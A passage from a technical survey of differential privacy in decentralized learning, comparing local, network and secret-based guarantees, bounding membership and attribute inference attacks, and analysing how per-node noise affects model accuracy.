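4. All participants except the victim collude, and no useful seed remains hidden.

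The definition becomes local DP when it protects against full collusion. At the other extreme, if all the messages also count as secrets, the observer sees only the final model and the definition becomes central DP.

### Four hard cases

The table shows which guarantees hold when an observer goes beyond reading its own messages.

| Guarantee | Every link tapped | Victim's two neighbours collude | Participant sends crafted models | Node publishes its final model |
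|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | no | no | no | yes, if this is the protected output |
| Local DP | yes | yes | yes, if the victim follows the protocol | yes |
| Network and pairwise DP | no | only in the versions for groups | not in general | only if the view includes it |
| Secret-based local DP | yes, while the seeds stay hidden | only if calibrated for groups | not claimed | yes |

Network DP assumes secure channels. If an eavesdropper reads the messages, only the noise a node added itself protects that node. Muffliato still gives a definite local ε in this case, because every node adds noise. But Cyffers and Bellet's simplest ring algorithm adds noise only once every n − 1 steps, so an eavesdropper can subtract successive totals and recover most records exactly.

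Encryption hides what nodes send but not necessarily who is communicating. In *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation*, Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon (2025) criticize network DP for assuming that the observer doesn't know who is communicating. The criticism applies to the random route above and to random graphs that stay secret, but not to Muffliato's fixed-graph results, because Cyffers and colleagues assume there that the graph is public.

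Secret-based privacy holds against someone tapping the network, but it depends on the encryption that protected the seeds. Someone who stores the traffic and later breaks the encryption could remove the shared noise. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026) contrasts local DP, which holds against attackers with unlimited computing power, with computational DP, which holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

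In the running total, B and D sit on either side of C. Before D publishes the sum, B alone learns nothing about C's record, and D's view alone has a μ of 0.58. If they collude, they can subtract what B sent from what D received. Only C's noise then protects C's record, with a μ of 1, which local DP already allows for.

Cyffers and Bellet extend network DP to any group of up to c colluders by merging their views, and Cyffers and colleagues do the same for pairwise network DP. A node linked to any colluder then has only local protection. In a random graph of 1,000 nodes where any two nodes have a 1.4% chance of being linked, a node has a 24% chance of being linked to at least one of 20 colluders. In some well-connected graphs of n nodes, a group whose size grows only as log n can receive every message. Cyffers and colleagues conclude that no meaningful gain over local DP is possible against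 all groups of that size.

Colluding neighbours do as much damage to secret-based privacy on a ring, because together they know every seed the victim shares. They can subtract all the shared noise, leaving only the victim's independent noise, which in DECOR has about 1/n of the variance that local DP would require. On a ring of 100 nodes, the Rényi loss therefore rises about a hundredfold and μ about tenfold. More links help because some of the victim's seeds then stay hidden from the colluders. If a node has only one neighbour, that neighbour can subtract the shared noise alone, so Allouah and colleagues require a network that stays connected when any one node is removed.

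Local DP holds even if an attacker sends the victim a crafted model, as long as the victim clips its gradients and adds fresh noise. The crafted model can change which gradient the victim computes, but it can't push the clipped gradient's norm above the clipping threshold or reduce the noise. Similar reasoning should apply to secret-based privacy if the honest nodes follow the protocol, but Allouah and colleagues claim their guarantee only when all participants follow it.

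Network DP is more fragile because nodes rely on one another's noise. If B leaves its noise out of the running total, C's μ for A's record rises from 0.71 to 1. Cyffers and Bellet identify one exception. On their random route, colluders can bias the choice of the next node without weakening the guarantee, because the route is random again once it leaves them.

Even honest training raises a difficulty for network DP. Koskela and Kulkarni (2025), in *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning*, study what a single node observes, using a proof by Bellet and colleagues that allows gradients to depend on earlier messages. They note that their formal guarantee requires each gradient to depend only on the data and on what the observer has seen. In ordinary training, gradients also depend on models that the observer never receives.

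None of these guarantees protects the model from sabotage. *Network-Aware Differential Privacy* (2025) reviews attacks in which corrupted participants send extreme false reports to a server, and states that the noise participants add makes these attacks more effective when ε is small.

**Publication.** Under local and secret-based DP, publishing a node's final model causes no further privacy loss, because the observer already has the messages from which the node computes it. Under network DP, publication gives every participant new information. B learns nothing about C's record until D publishes the sum. B can then subtract the total it passed on, which leaves the records of C and D masked by two nodes' noise, with a μ of 0.71 for C's record. Outsiders, whom network DP doesn't cover, also receive their first message. Sabater and colleagues avoid the problem by including all final messages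 in the adversary's view from the start.

### Why network and secret-based privacy have no fixed order

Allouah and colleagues call network DP and secret-based privacy orthogonal, because the first assumes that some messages are hidden from the attacker and the second assumes that some seeds are. An algorithm can have a strong guarantee under one and a weak guarantee under the other. Cyffers and Bellet's random route uses no seeds, so its secret-based guarantee is the same as its local one, while its network DP guarantee is much stronger. Conversely, if a node with a single neighbour masks its model with noise that the two share, the noise protects the model from an eavesdropper but not from the neighbour.

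A secret-based guarantee is clearly stronger than network DP only when it covers curious participants. Such a participant sees everything that a network DP observer sees, and more, so a bound against the participant also holds under network DP. Koskela and Kulkarni compare noisy averaging with DECOR at the same ε, but this doesn't mean the two give equal protection. They point out that DECOR protects against the stronger adversary, while noisy averaging needs no shared seeds.

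### Average losses and close neighbours

Pairwise DP gives a separate privacy loss for every pair of nodes, which makes an algorithm's overall privacy hard to summarize. Cyffers and colleagues therefore average the loss to an observer v over all the other nodes. For Muffliato, that average is αΔ²T_v/(2nσ²), where T_v is the number of exchanges involving v. They set the noise so that the average stays within ε even for the observer that learns most.

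Muffliato states that this average is not a proper privacy guarantee. With 1,000 nodes and an observer that takes part in ten exchanges, the privacy loss of the observer's direct neighbour is 100 times the average. If the average is 1 at α = 2, the neighbour's loss is 100, which corresponds to a μ of 10 and practically no protection. Sabater and colleagues, whose own definition uses the worst case, also object to reporting an average. Muffliato's claim to nearly match central DP on expander graphs concerns the average, so it doesn't show that each node has central-level protection from its neighbours.

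Changing the network during training can bring the worst-case protection closer to the average. Cyffers and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on networks of 2,000 and 4,000 nodes, drawing a new random graph after each gradient step. Every node had clearly better protection than under local DP because no pair stayed neighbours for long.

Cyffers and colleagues defend weaker protection against close neighbours on a fixed network, arguing that it can match what people expect. A patient, for example, may trust a family doctor more than other doctors, and other doctors more than a regional agency. Over Bluetooth, direct neighbours are physically close and can already see things such as a person's approximate age. They cite Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy expectations depend partly on who receives the information.

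The argument works only if participants are linked to people they trust. A relative or colleague may be more curious about a person's records than a stranger, and in an open network an attacker can choose to become a neighbour. Random graphs mix information well, but they also make strangers neighbours. Cyffers and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse variable budgets to justify weaker protection than they would otherwise offer. A node that didn't choose its neighbours for their trustworthiness should judge the algorithm by its largest pairwise loss.

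## How far noise limits membership and attribute inference

A guarantee's ε or μ limits how often the observer it covers can guess correctly. For membership inference, this limit follows directly from the definition of DP. Attribute inference needs more careful analysis, because a model can reveal a person's missing field even if their record was never in the training data.

### The cap on membership attacks

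In the membership game, a fair coin decides whether the target record comes from the training data. Let TPR be the share of members that the attacker recognizes, and FPR the share of non-members that it mistakes for members. The outputs that lead the attacker to answer "member" form a set, so the DP inequality applies to them:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The outputs that lead to "non-member" form another set, which gives

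1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, add the two inequalities and rearrange them to get

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

The left side is the attacker's advantage. When both answers are equally likely, the attacker guesses correctly with probability (1 + advantage)/2, which is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) if δ is negligible. This limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73.1% at ε = 1, 95.3% at ε = 3 and 99.97% at ε = 8, the last of which rules out almost nothing.

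Gaussian noise allows a tighter bound on the attacker's accuracy. In the worst case that μ-Gaussian DP allows, the attacker has to decide which of two bell curves, with means μ standard deviations apart, an observation came from. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best rule puts the threshold halfway between the means, so accuracy is at most Φ(μ/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. In the earlier ring example, node A's noise gave a μ of 1, so the limit is 69.1%. Its neighbour B reaches this limit by guessing from the sign of A's message.

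An attacker can reduce false alarms by raising its threshold. To mistake only 1% of non-members for members, it must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the non-members' mean, where it finds at most a fraction Φ(μ − 2.33) of the members.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Accuracy cap from that ε | Accuracy cap from μ | Members found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 59.9% | 3.4% |
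| 1 | 4.4 | 98.8% | 69.1% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 10 | over 99.9% | 84.1% | 37% |
| 3 | 17 | over 99.9% | 93.3% | 75% |

The two caps apply to the same noise but differ because an ε quoted at a tiny δ has to cover rare outputs that expose the record, while most outputs reveal much less. A Gaussian mechanism with an ε of 4.4 therefore protects better than one would expect from its ε.

A balanced guess is also an artificial situation. *Bounding Membership Inference* gives a cap for other starting odds. If a fraction p of the candidate records are members, *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that the chance that a record flagged as a member really is one is at most

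1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p).

Suppose one in 100 people in a region is in a hospital's training data. At ε = 1, at most 2.7% of the people an attacker flags as members really are members, and at ε = 3 at most 17%. At ε = 8 the limit is 97%, so the low starting odds no longer protect members. They also offer less protection against an attacker who already has reason to think the target was a patient there.

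### Why known attacks can fail at a large ε

Companies have often deployed DP with an ε of 7 or more, where the first cap is useless. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which an ε of 8 or more still stopped the best attacks of 2022. But *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that inspects the model's internals and found that DP might be effective only if ε is small enough.

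Part of the explanation is that DP protects against an attacker who knows every record except the target's, while real attackers usually know much less. Suppose a node holds 100 records, each with 100 yes/no answers coded as +1 or −1, and both answers are equally likely. The node publishes the average record, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to each of the 100 numbers. Each record has Euclidean length 10, so blanking one out moves the average by 10/100 = 0.1, and μ is 0.1/0.01 = 10. An attacker who knows the other 99 records can subtract them and be practically certain whether the target's record is there.

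An attacker who knows only the target's answers can multiply each answer by the published average for that question and add up the products. The expected total is 1 if the target is in the data and 0 if not. But the other people's answers make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 1, so this attacker is right only about 69% of the time. This variation acts as extra noise that the guarantee doesn't account for.

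Lowy and colleagues turn this idea into a definition, practical membership privacy. The attacker knows a pool of 2n records, from which the n training records were drawn at random, but doesn't know which ones were drawn. The definition requires the DP inequality to hold between the cases where the target is and isn't among the n. In simulations, they used the exponential mechanism, which picks one option at random and favours those with a low loss. For some pools, the mechanism's practical ε was 75 times smaller than its DP ε. For those pools, a DP ε of 7.5 limits the attacker to 52.5% accuracy.

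In the simulations, protection was weaker when the records were more spread out, because an outlier is easier to detect. With a single training record, the two definitions are equivalent for pure ε-DP, since there are no other records to mask it. A node that holds one record and sends noisy messages to its neighbours therefore does not get this extra protection. The new definition is also much weaker than DP in general. Lowy and colleagues construct an algorithm that has no finite ε but still limits the practical attacker to two correct guesses in three.

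The other records also do less to conceal a member when each record contains more information. If the people in the example answer 10,000 questions instead of 100, a member's total averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The less informed attacker is now almost always right, and its accuracy stays above 99.9% even if the node raises the noise tenfold, to 0.1 per number. A record now has length 100, so the node needs noise with a standard deviation of 1 to bring μ down to 1. The attacker is then right about 69% of the time, almost exactly the cap, even though it knows none of the other records.

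*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) analyses attacks of this kind on averages of yes/no and normally distributed data. It calls an attack robust if it succeeds on very noisy statistics, whatever the source of the noise. The example favours the attacker because its answers are independent, whereas many fields in real records largely repeat one another. Still, the calculation shows why noise that is large compared with each number may protect little when a message contains many numbers.

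How well noise protects also depends on what the attacker sees. Someone who downloads a finished model sees one set of parameters, whereas privacy accounting usually assumes an observer who sees every noisy step. In decentralized training, a neighbour's view is much closer to that assumption because it receives a model in every round. In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied federated learning and found that existing defences were often ineffective against attacks that track a record's loss across many snapshots. Experiments on finished models may therefore overstate how well noise protects against a neighbour who keeps old messages.

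### Guessing a missing field

For attribute inference, the cap has to start from what the attacker could guess anyway. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, assume an attacker who knows all the other records and has some prior idea of the target's. Let b be the success rate of that attacker's best guess without the protected output. They prove that

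success with the output ≤ 1 − f(b),

where f(b) is the smallest share of members that a membership attack can miss if its false-alarm rate is b. The success of attribute inference is therefore at most the share of members that the best membership attack finds at a false-alarm rate of b. The same bound covers reconstruction and re-identification. For Gaussian noise it becomes

success ≤ Φ(μ + Φ⁻¹(b)).

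If the missing field is one of 100 equally likely postcodes, b is 1%, and at μ = 1 the attacker can identify the right one at most 9.2% of the time. With ten equally likely values, the cap is 39%. For a yes/no field with even odds, the formula gives 84%, but if μ covers replacing one record with another, the two possible records are neighbours and the tighter membership cap of 69.1% applies. For any b, the formula gives a maximum gain over b of 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, or 38 percentage points at μ = 1.

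The new bound is considerably tighter than older ones. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard calculation implies that an attribute attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over its baseline. The limit falls to 73 points with a calculation based on Rényi DP, and to 52 with the bound of Kulynych and colleagues. A tighter bound lets a designer keep the same limit on risk with less noise, about 20% less in their tests. In one test, where GPT-2, a language model, was fine-tuned to classify text, the reduction in noise raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

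The gain can also understate harm. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 99.99% of the time. A model that exposed every sick person would raise the attacker's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, the largest gain possible.

### What the rest of the population reveals

The attacker in this bound already knows every other record, so the baseline includes anything the attacker can infer about the target from those records. DP limits only what the attacker can additionally learn from the target's own record.

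Suppose several hospitals train a model that predicts the right dose of a drug from age, weight and a genetic marker. Only 5% of patients carry the marker, but 60% of those who need a low dose do. An attacker knows that Maria takes a low dose and wants to find out whether she carries the marker.

1. Before seeing any model, the attacker knows only the 5% figure and answers "no". For low-dose patients like Maria, this is right 40% of the time.
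2. A model trained without Maria's record reveals the link between dose and marker. The attacker now answers "yes" and is right 60% of the time.
3. If Maria's record is in the training data and the guarantee is μ = 0.1, the attacker can be right at most Φ(0.1 + 0.253) = 63.8% of the time.

The model raises the attacker's success by up to 23.8 percentage points, and the privacy guarantee limits only 3.8 of them. The other 20 would have been there even if Maria had refused to take part. More noise would reduce those 20 points only by making the model worse at learning how dose depends on the marker, which is what the hospitals want it to learn.

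In experiments, an attacker's success at guessing the marker for patients in the training data should be compared with its success on similar patients outside the training data. If the attacker is right for 60% of patients in both groups, the attack has revealed a fact about the population, and record-level DP has not failed.

### Similar records and facts about a whole node

The membership cap assumes that the target's presence changes only one record. If a patient has k near-identical scans at the same hospital, either all of them are present or none are, so a guarantee of ε per scan weakens to kε for the patient, and μ likewise becomes kμ. At ε = 0.1 per scan, the cap on the attacker's accuracy is 52.5% for one scan, 73.1% for ten, 95.3% for 30 and 99.97% for 80.

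The records of different people can also resemble one another. Humphries and colleagues consider a city with several hospitals, one of which trains a model on its own patients. The attacker must decide whether a person's record was in the training data, and all the non-members come from the other hospitals. In the extreme case, all n records at a hospital are identical. The attacker then only has to work out which kind of record the model was trained on, and the bound on the likelihood ratio grows from e^ε to as much as e^(nε).

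Humphries and colleagues tested milder versions of this with small neural networks trained centrally under DP, using census, criminal-justice, school and hospital data. In one experiment, they split census records into two clusters, trained on one and took the non-members from the other. The attacks were not designed to exploit differences between the clusters, but they did much better than when members and non-members came from the same population. In some cases, the attacks identified every member despite DP.

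These attacks arguably recognize a population rather than a person. Humphries and colleagues agree that DP itself hasn't failed, since it was never meant to hide what many records have in common. But the distinction doesn't help a patient if the attacker knows that the record belongs to one of a few hospitals and wants to know which. This is a natural question in decentralized learning, where each message comes from a known node with its own population.

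Facts about a node's dataset as a whole are even harder to hide. Suppose 30% of a hospital's 1,000 patients have diabetes, and the hospital reports this share with noise added. Replacing one patient changes the share by at most 0.001, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives each patient a μ of 1, which is reasonable protection. But the reported share will usually lie between 29.8% and 30.2%, which reveals the hospital's true share almost exactly.

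To protect the whole dataset, the hospital must assume that the share could be anything from 0 to 1. The sensitivity is then 1, so a μ of 1 takes 1,000 times as much noise, which makes the report useless on its own. If 10,000 hospitals do the same, however, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the average still reveals the overall share while node-level noise hides each hospital's own.

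Noise on individual records often fails to hide such facts for the same reason. *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) explains, for the release of text collections, that zero-mean noise largely cancels when someone adds up many records.

### Tests in decentralized training

Touat and colleagues repeated their confidence-based attack on models trained with noise, using the Purchase100 shopping records and 150 nodes in regular graphs. Each node trained with DP-SGD, which clips gradients and adds Gaussian noise. They varied ε, held δ at 10⁻⁵, and compared fixed neighbours with changing ones.

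Noise made the attack less successful and the models less accurate, especially when ε was below 25. A network with changing neighbours at ε = 50 produced much more accurate models than one with fixed neighbours at ε = 25, and the attack on it was less successful. Changing neighbours therefore reduced this attack's success more than halving ε did.

The budgets in this experiment guarantee little privacy. If the noise had the effect of a single Gaussian mechanism, an ε of 25 would correspond to a μ of about 4 and cap the attacker's accuracy at 98%. The results therefore show only how one attack performed, and a better one could be far more accurate without violating the guarantee. The ε also covers only one record, not all of a node's data, although Touat and colleagues write of DP at the node level. They used the software library Opacus, whose DP-SGD clips the gradient of each record.

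In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Topology-Aware Privacy Amplification in Decentralized Learning*, Tomassen (2026) trained small image-recognition networks on CIFAR-100 with 100 nodes, each holding about 400 pictures. In the main experiments, any two nodes had an 8% chance of being linked, so a node had about eight neighbours. Every neighbour attacked the model it received in the last round, treating pictures with a low loss as members. Tomassen reported the AUC, the ranking score that Ji and colleagues used, for each node's most successful neighbour. Accuracy is the share of predictions in which the right label is among the model's five best guesses; random guessing would score 5%.

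Besides noise, Tomassen tested chunking, in which a node sends only part of its model in each round. One version divides the model into as many pieces as the node has neighbours and sends each neighbour a different piece. Another divides every node's model into the same number of pieces and sends a random selection. ChunkDP combines the first version with noise that is weaker for nodes with more neighbours.

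| Defence | Attack AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 48% |
| DP-SGD | 0.46 | 23% |
| One piece per neighbour | 0.73 | 45% |
| 8 pieces at every node | 0.70 | 47% |
| 128 pieces at every node | 0.56 | 32% |
| ChunkDP | 0.53 | 30% |

DP-SGD stopped the attack but halved the accuracy. An AUC of 0.46 doesn't indicate better privacy than the 0.5 of random guessing, since an attacker who reversed its answers would reach 0.54. Chunking alone reduced accuracy less, but it allowed more leakage and has no DP guarantee. Tomassen also presents ChunkDP as a heuristic without a formal guarantee.

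The DP-SGD result again shows a large gap between the formal guarantee and the measured attack. Tomassen used a noise multiplier of 0.5, so the noise's standard deviation was half the clipping bound. If blanking out a record removes a gradient whose length equals that bound, each step that uses the record has a μ of 1/0.5 = 2. After 25 such steps the total is √25 × 2 = 10, unless the analysis counts the privacy gained by choosing batches at random. A μ of 10 gives almost no formal protection, yet the attack failed. One likely reason is that the attack relies on a difference in loss between members and non-members, and a model that has learned so little fits its training pictures hardly any better than new ones. An attack that examined the parameters directly might do better.

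It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the noise. Tomassen tried 21 settings of ChunkDP, with noise multipliers from 0.1 to 0.7 and clipping bounds from 1 to 2. On the main network, the AUC stayed between roughly 0.53 and 0.57 throughout. On a denser network, where nodes had about 16 neighbours, the results depended more on the clipping bound than on the amount of noise. ChunkDP divides the multiplier by the number of neighbours, so at the lowest setting a node with 16 neighbours used a multiplier of about 0.006, which is hardly any noise. Clipping may therefore have provided much of the protection by limiting how closely a model could fit unusual pictures, but clipping without noise gives no DP guarantee.

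Tomassen assumed that neighbours don't collude and don't combine the pieces they receive over several rounds. The tests measured the attack only at the end of training, so they don't show how well the defences would work against the attacks that use many snapshots, which Bai and colleagues describe.

Bai and colleagues also found a problem when only some participants defend themselves, as could easily happen in a network where each node chooses its own noise. In their federated experiments, the attacker could no longer tell a defended participant's records from those of outsiders, but it could easily tell them from the records of undefended participants, because the model behaved differently on the two groups. A defended node's DP guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the attacker is comparing a record at that node with an unprotected record at another node.

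### Evidence on attributes

Neither Touat and colleagues nor Tomassen tested attribute inference, so their results don't show how well noise stops an attacker from inferring a record's missing field in peer-to-peer training. The closest evidence is in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, by Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024). They trained models centrally and gave the attacker gradients computed on separate batches of private data. The attacker tried to infer a missing field of a record, a property shared by all the records in a batch, the proportion of records with some property, or which user the data came from. The five datasets covered census and health records, speech and faces.

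Larger batches made these attacks more successful when every record in the batch shared the sensitive property, because averaging reduces the differences between records but keeps what they have in common. DP-SGD adds to this effect, since the noise that protects one record shrinks in the average in inverse proportion to the batch size. On the census data with no defence, an attacker with only 100 records of its own to practise on could infer a batch's shared property with an AUC of 0.92. Gradients from several rounds made the attacker more confident.

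Li and colleagues compared DP-SGD with four other defences: removing small parts of the gradient, sending only the signs of its entries, adding perturbations designed to mislead an attacker, and training the model to pass on less information about its inputs. They tested each defence against an attacker who didn't know about it and against one who adapted to it. Most of the alternatives worked only against the attacker who didn't know about them. DP-SGD performed consistently against both, but stopping the attacks completely often took so much noise that the model was no longer useful.

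They also measured worst-case leakage by planting artificial records designed to make attribute inference easy. They argue from the results that a large ε can be acceptable when attribute inference is the main concern. That conclusion applies to the fields of individual records, and it holds only to the extent that their attacks were close to the best possible.

Peer-to-peer training differs from these experiments in ways that could make leakage either higher or lower. A neighbour usually receives a model that mixes several nodes' data, not an exact gradient, which should make attribute inference harder. But a node's own records often have much in common, as a hospital's patient records or one person's messages do, and a neighbour can observe the node over hundreds of rounds. Li and colleagues found the most leakage under those conditions.

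## Independent noise at every participant and what it costs in accuracy

A node that does not trust any other participant can add fresh noise to every gradient it uses. This gives it local differential privacy but greatly reduces accuracy.

### One noisy round, step by step

The idea comes from distributed optimization, where Huang, Mitra and Vaidya proposed in 2015 that participants add noise to the estimates they exchange. In 2018 Aurélien Bellet and three co-authors brought noisy updates to peer-to-peer learning, with a personal model for each participant. For neural networks, the usual version combines gossip averaging with DP-SGD. Bayrooti, Gao and Prorok (2023), in *Generalizing Differentially Private Decentralized Deep Learning with Multi-Agent Consensus*, set it out line by line. In each round, every node

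1. sends its model to its neighbours and receives theirs;
2. draws a random batch from its own data, with L records on average;
3. computes a separate gradient for each record and clips it to length c;
4. adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate and divides by L;
5. averages the models with the weights in W and takes a step against the noisy gradient.

If g̃ᵢ is node i's noisy gradient, its new model is

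θᵢ(new) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ θⱼ − η g̃ᵢ.

In the earlier ring example, the nodes took the gradient step before averaging. The order doesn't affect privacy, because a node's records influence its messages only through g̃ᵢ, and everything after that is post-processing.

The node must clip each record's gradient separately, which reduces the sensitivity of the batch average to 2c/L. If it clipped only the average, replacing one record could move that average from one side of the limit to the other, and the sensitivity would be 2c for a batch of any size.

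Adding noise to the parameters does not give this reduction. In *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), a federated method for language models, each participant clips its trained parameters and adds noise to them just before sending them. One record could in principle completely change the outcome of local training, so the sensitivity is up to 2c however many records the participant holds. Adding noise to the gradient therefore reduces accuracy less when the aim is to protect single records, but this advantage disappears when the aim is to protect a node's whole dataset.

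Perturbing the objective means adding one random term to it for a whole run of local training. *Using Decentralized Aggregation for Federated Learning with Differential Privacy* (Saleh, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues, 2023) describes a federated test of this method by Choudhury and colleagues on two collections of health records. The noise gave strong privacy but made the models worse at predicting drug reactions and deaths.

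### How much noise a guarantee takes

Suppose 100 nodes train for 100 rounds. Each holds one record, uses it in every round and clips its gradient to length 1. If neighbouring datasets differ by blanking out a record, the sensitivity is 1. Each node wants a total μ of 1, so it can afford a μ of 0.1 per round, and the noise on every coordinate needs a standard deviation of

σ = sensitivity × √T / μ = 1 × √100 / 1 = 10.

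With d parameters, the noise has a typical length of σ√d. For a model with 1,000 parameters and σ = 10, that is about 316, while the gradient has a length of at most 1.

| Gradient estimate | Noise per coordinate | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One node's own | 10 | 316 |
| Average of all 100 noisy gradients | 1 | 32 |
| Trusted aggregator's average, with noise added once | 0.1 | 3.2 |

The last two rows again show the gap between local and central DP. With 100 nodes, the noise vector in the average is √100 = 10 times as long without a trusted aggregator.

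Training can succeed even when the noise is longer than the gradient, because the noise points in a new random direction every round. If all 100 gradients pointed the same way, they would add up to a length of 100. Along that direction, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 100 for a single node, 10 for the network average and 1 for the trusted aggregator. The network average therefore moves in the right direction, although a single node might not. But the noise also pushes the model in the other 999 directions, where there is nothing to learn. This raises the loss, and a larger model has more of these directions.

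With 1,000 records per node instead of one, every noise level in the table falls by a factor of 1,000, but the tenfold gap remains. Using random batches further reduces the noise required. In *Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction*, Fan, Luo and Zhang (2026) trained for 9,500 rounds at ε = 4 with noise only 2.46 times the clipping bound, because each record had a 2% chance of taking part in any round. If every record had taken part in every round, a μ of 1 would have required noise about 97 times the bound.

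### Where the accuracy goes

Noise leaves an error that further training can't remove. In the four-node ring with records 12, 0, 6 and 6 and a learning rate of ½, ignoring clipping, the network's mean approaches the right answer, 6, if there is no noise. If every node adds noise with a standard deviation of 8 to its gradients, the mean keeps fluctuating around 6 with a standard deviation of 2.3. Lowering the learning rate to 0.1 reduces the fluctuation to 0.9, but the mean then covers a tenth of the remaining distance per round instead of half. The extra rounds use up privacy budget, so every round needs more noise.

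Bayrooti and colleagues prove more generally that if the underlying algorithm approaches the best solution at a steady rate, the private version does too, until its error is of order σ. Their proof derives this error from the length of the noise vector, so the error also grows with √d.

Clipping causes a different error, which remains even without noise. Suppose node A holds 12 and the other three nodes hold 0, so the best model is 3. With gradients clipped at 4, A's gradient pushes the shared model θ up with size 4, while the other three gradients each push it down with size θ. The model settles where 3θ = 4, at about 1.33. Raising the clipping bound reduces this bias but requires proportionally more noise.

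Slow mixing weakens the benefit of averaging. In the example with 100 nodes, the noise falls from 316 to 32 only if the averaging reaches the whole network. On a ring where each node gives equal weight to itself and its two neighbours, one averaging step reduces the noise only to 316/√3, or 183.

Bayrooti and colleagues saw this kind of effect with ten nodes trained on handwritten digits. A node on the edge of the network approached agreement more slowly than a well-connected one when training was private, but the difference was minimal without noise. They also varied the connectivity of the whole network, with each node holding only one of the ten digits. The basic algorithm was about equally accurate at the three higher levels of connectivity and worse at the lowest. They conclude that a network can have fewer links without losing accuracy as long as its connectivity stays above a threshold,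 but they tested only four levels, so their estimate of the threshold is rough.

Finally, nodes with different data end up with different models. On the ring with records 12, 0, 6 and 6, without noise or clipping, the models of A, B, C and D settle at about 6.2, 5.8, 5.0 and 7.0. Their mean is still exactly 6 because all four losses have the same shape. In a neural network, the differences between nodes' models also harm the shared model.

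These losses are hard to separate in practice, but Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report enough settings in *DPDL* to compare some of them. They trained a small image-recognition model on CIFAR-10, dividing the images among 10, 20 or 30 nodes. The table gives the basic algorithm's test accuracy on a bipartite network, where the nodes form two groups and links run only between the groups.

| Nodes | Labels across nodes | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
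|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | very uneven | 48.2% | 48.9% | 48.7% |
| 10 | less uneven | 49.3% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| 30 | very uneven | 37.2% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| 30 | less uneven | 40.7% | 45.1% | 46.1% |

With ten nodes, raising ε from 2 to 8 and distributing the labels more evenly added only 1.6 percentage points to accuracy in total. Most of the remaining error must have had other causes, such as clipping, slow optimization or the small network. With 30 nodes, each holding a third as much data, raising ε from 2 to 8 added 7.9 points when the labels were very unevenly distributed.

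### What the convergence bounds predict

For losses with many valleys, as in neural networks, proofs usually bound the squared length of the overall gradient, averaged over training. A small value means that the model has reached a nearly flat point, which need not be the best one. For n nodes with J records each, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DP-CSGP*, give a bound proportional to

√(d · log(1/δ)) / (√n · J · ε).

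Halving ε doubles the bound, and so does quadrupling the number of parameters. If each new node brings its own J records, the bound falls in proportion to 1/√n. But if a fixed number of records M is divided among more nodes, each node holds J = M/n records and the bound rises in proportion to √n. This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, where accuracy fell as the number of nodes grew, especially at ε = 2. With a single node, the formula describes central training, so a trusted server holding all nJ records would have a bound √n times smaller than n nodes holding J records each.

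The network's structure is absent from this formula only because Zhu and colleagues assume a great deal of data. Their full bound has another term, proportional to n²/(1 − λ)², where λ describes how slowly the network mixes. On the ring of 100 nodes with a spectral gap of 0.0013, the factor 1/(1 − λ)² is about 600,000. To keep this term small, Zhu and colleagues require J to grow as n^2.5, so doubling the nodes requires 5.7 times as many records at each.

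A more serious limitation is that the theorem can leave far too little noise to hide a record in the step that uses it. The theorem prescribes the number of steps, each of which uses one randomly chosen record. Substituting that number into the paper's noise formula gives a standard deviation of G/√d, where G is the largest allowed gradient and d is the number of model parameters. For ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters, this is roughly G/3,300.

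The paper's privacy result doesn't cover such a case. It holds only if ε is below a constant times T/J². If the constants in both theorems are 1, then with 5,000 records per node and ε = 1, the privacy result requires more than 25 million steps, while the accuracy theorem prescribes less than one. The bound is therefore a useful guide to how the error scales, but it doesn't guarantee privacy and accuracy together for a network of that size.

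The formula also omits clipping. Zhu and colleagues assume that no gradient exceeds G, although they clip gradients in their experiments. Fan and colleagues likewise assume that clipping never takes effect, and they leave the bias it causes to future work.

### Sending fewer bits

In the basic algorithm, a node sends its whole model to every neighbour in every round. In DP-CSGP, by Zhu and colleagues, a node instead sends a compressed version of the difference between its current model and the copy its neighbours already hold. Whatever the compression leaves out remains in the difference, so the node can send it later. The noise is already in the model before compression, so compression uses no privacy budget.

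DP-CSGP also works when some links run in only one direction. In such a network, a node can control the weights of what it sends but not of what it receives, so plain averaging would give some nodes more influence than others. Each node therefore also sends a number that starts at 1 and goes through the same averaging as the model. Dividing the model by this number removes the imbalance.

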